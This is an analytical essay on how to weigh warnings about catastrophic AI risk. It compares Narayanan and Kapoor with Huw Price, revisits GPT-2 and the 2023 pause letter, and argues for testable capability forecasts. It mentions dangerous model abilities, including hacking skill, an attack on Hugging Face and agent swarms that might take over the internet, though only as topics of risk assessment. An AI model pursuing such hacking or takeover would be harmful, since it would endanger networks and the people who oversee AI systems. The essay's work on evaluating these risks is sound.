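Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in the same way, so they think governments should fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

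Astronomers had time to keep observing the asteroid because they knew the date of the possible impact. If a mission to deflect it had needed five years, they could have spent about two years measuring before they had to decide. Nobody knows when a dangerous successor will arrive or how long the safeguards will take to build. The most direct way to learn about a more capable model is also to build it, which brings the danger closer in a way that observing an asteroid does not. Evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

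In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA managers had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, but the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put it at about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers had also warned against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. Price thinks people who want to dismiss the risk from AI should have to meet a very high standard of proof, because so much depends on their being right.

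Such a rule could seem to forbid anything for which somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. Price replies that many experts' probability estimates for AI are far from tiny. This answers the worry about absurdly small probabilities, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the estimates have no sound basis, since forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Price doesn't think this excuses anyone from deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice.

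Some decisions are easy even when estimates of a risk differ widely. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, and estimates of the risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The measure is worth $500 million on the lowest estimate and $500 billion on the highest. If it costs $100 million, everyone should support it. If it costs $50 billion, people should support it if they trust the high estimate but not if they trust the low one.

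The remaining disagreement is about which mistake is worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price treats AI like the emergency room. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the court's, because they think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Both positions can be right about different measures, since testing a model for dangerous abilities restricts hardly anyone and even a small probability of harm is enough to justify it, but banning all open-weight models would need a much stronger case.

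### The danger in the next model

In *Import AI 458* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that people "might soon" be able to build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Both warnings may be correct, but these phrases set no date, so Clark and Pachocki could repeat them every year without ever being wrong.

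If the danger always lies in the next model, each model is safe enough to release when its turn comes. Sceptics conclude that warnings about the next model are false alarms, while people who want a halt conclude that the argument permits every release.

GPT-2 is the usual example of a false alarm. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

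No disaster followed the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019, which counts against the fear about that model. The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of harm, since anyone could misuse the full model once it was out. But the general fear had some basis. In 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors, who opposed exaggerated claims about AI, named the explosion of synthetic media as a harm that was already happening. OpenAI was worried about a real kind of harm but expected it from too weak a model. The mistake also did little damage, because researchers had to wait only nine months for the full version.

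GPT-2 is a poor test of the argument about successors, because OpenAI's stated fear was about GPT-2 itself. It better illustrates how one release can lead to another. OpenAI treated the lack of visible misuse of each version as one reason to publish a larger one. That was reasonable for GPT-2, but the same procedure would not stop a developer from releasing its first dangerous model if the earlier versions had been harmless.

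The 2023 letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), was about successors. OpenAI had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come. Developers went on to train and release models much more capable than GPT-4, and by late 2026 none had caused a catastrophe.

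This refutes confident predictions that the next generation would be catastrophic, but not the letter, which gave no date or probability and asked developers to show that their systems were safe before training them. Mitchell complained at the time that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", so even after a clear disaster, people might still have argued about whether the warning had covered it.

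The models that followed GPT-4 acquired some of the abilities people had feared, as Mythos Preview's hacking skill and the attack on Hugging Face showed. The warning that successors would be more dangerous was therefore right, but the proposed six-month pause would have come very early. It would have ended in the autumn of 2023, about two and a half years before Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to offer to everyone.

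### What a quiet record shows

Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether each new generation of models has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe or no chance. The table shows how likely the first view is after five generations without a catastrophe.

| Claimed chance per generation | Chance of five quiet generations if the claim is true | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
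| 1% | 95% | 49% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

Five generations of models without a catastrophe are strong evidence against someone who gave each a 50% chance of causing one, but weak evidence against someone who said 5%. The evidence is weaker still if the danger grows with capability, because early models would not have been expected to do much harm. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasters who gave high odds for every generation, but a poor reason to dismiss the whole concern.

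Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar standard to evidence that seems to favour their own view. When GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay rose, they asked in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds. The same caution applies to conclusions drawn from one harmless release.

The people who want a halt are right that the first two premises can be used to excuse one release after another. Premise 5 is supposed to prevent this by counting against each release whatever it adds to the successor's risk. A company that says the danger lies in later systems but leaves out that effect is using only the part of the argument that suits it. Even with premise 5, somebody has to recognise the generation for which premise 1 is no longer true, and the evidence at that point will include a good record for every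 earlier model.

Developers, however, no longer always place the danger in the next model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about those models themselves. Outsiders may still doubt the reasons. In a comment quoted in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, Peter Wildeford played down the alarm over Mythos, arguing that Anthropic treats every frontier model as dangerous before release. He also pointed out that the model was very expensive to run, so caution may not have been the only reason to hold it back.

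### Predictions that could fail

A warning about successors is testable when it specifies a capability, a date and a probability. Amodei came close in September 2026 when he warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in September 2027, and evaluators could test the capability on a sealed copy of ordinary networks without waiting for an attack. But he wrote only "might" and gave no probability, so he could claim to be right whether or not it happened.

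Suppose he had said 30% and a sceptic had said 3%. If agents had the ability by the deadline, that would favour his view of AI over the sceptic's by a factor of ten, while if they didn't, it would favour the sceptic's by a factor of only about 1.4. One failed forecast of this kind therefore shows little, but if ten independent forecasts at 30% all failed, they would favour the sceptic's view by a factor of about 26.

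Forecasts of capabilities are better for this purpose than forecasts of catastrophes, because a warning can prevent the catastrophe it describes. If companies repair their networks in response to Amodei's warning and no attack succeeds, he could still have been right about the danger. The repairs don't change whether agents could have taken over the networks as they were in September 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptics, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A test of the second prediction could easily measure the wrong thing, because a model that changes people's opinions or gets them to give money to charity hasn't persuaded them to do something they would normally refuse to do out of self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they haven't settled how to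 allow for small human weaknesses, such as limited patience, which they would need to do before anyone ran a decisive test.

Critics ask people who favour strong government action to say how far it would go, for example whether it would include bans on open-weight models or approval for every release. Similarly, developers could state now which test result would make them withhold the next model, and people who want a halt could say which result would persuade them to end it.

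A capability forecast can't test the whole argument, since a model may gain a dangerous ability and never use it. But separate forecasts can test other premises. A company could publish the dates by which it expects a model to gain a dangerous ability and the safeguards to be ready. If the safeguards were repeatedly ready first and outside testers found that they worked, premise 4 would be wrong for that kind of danger.
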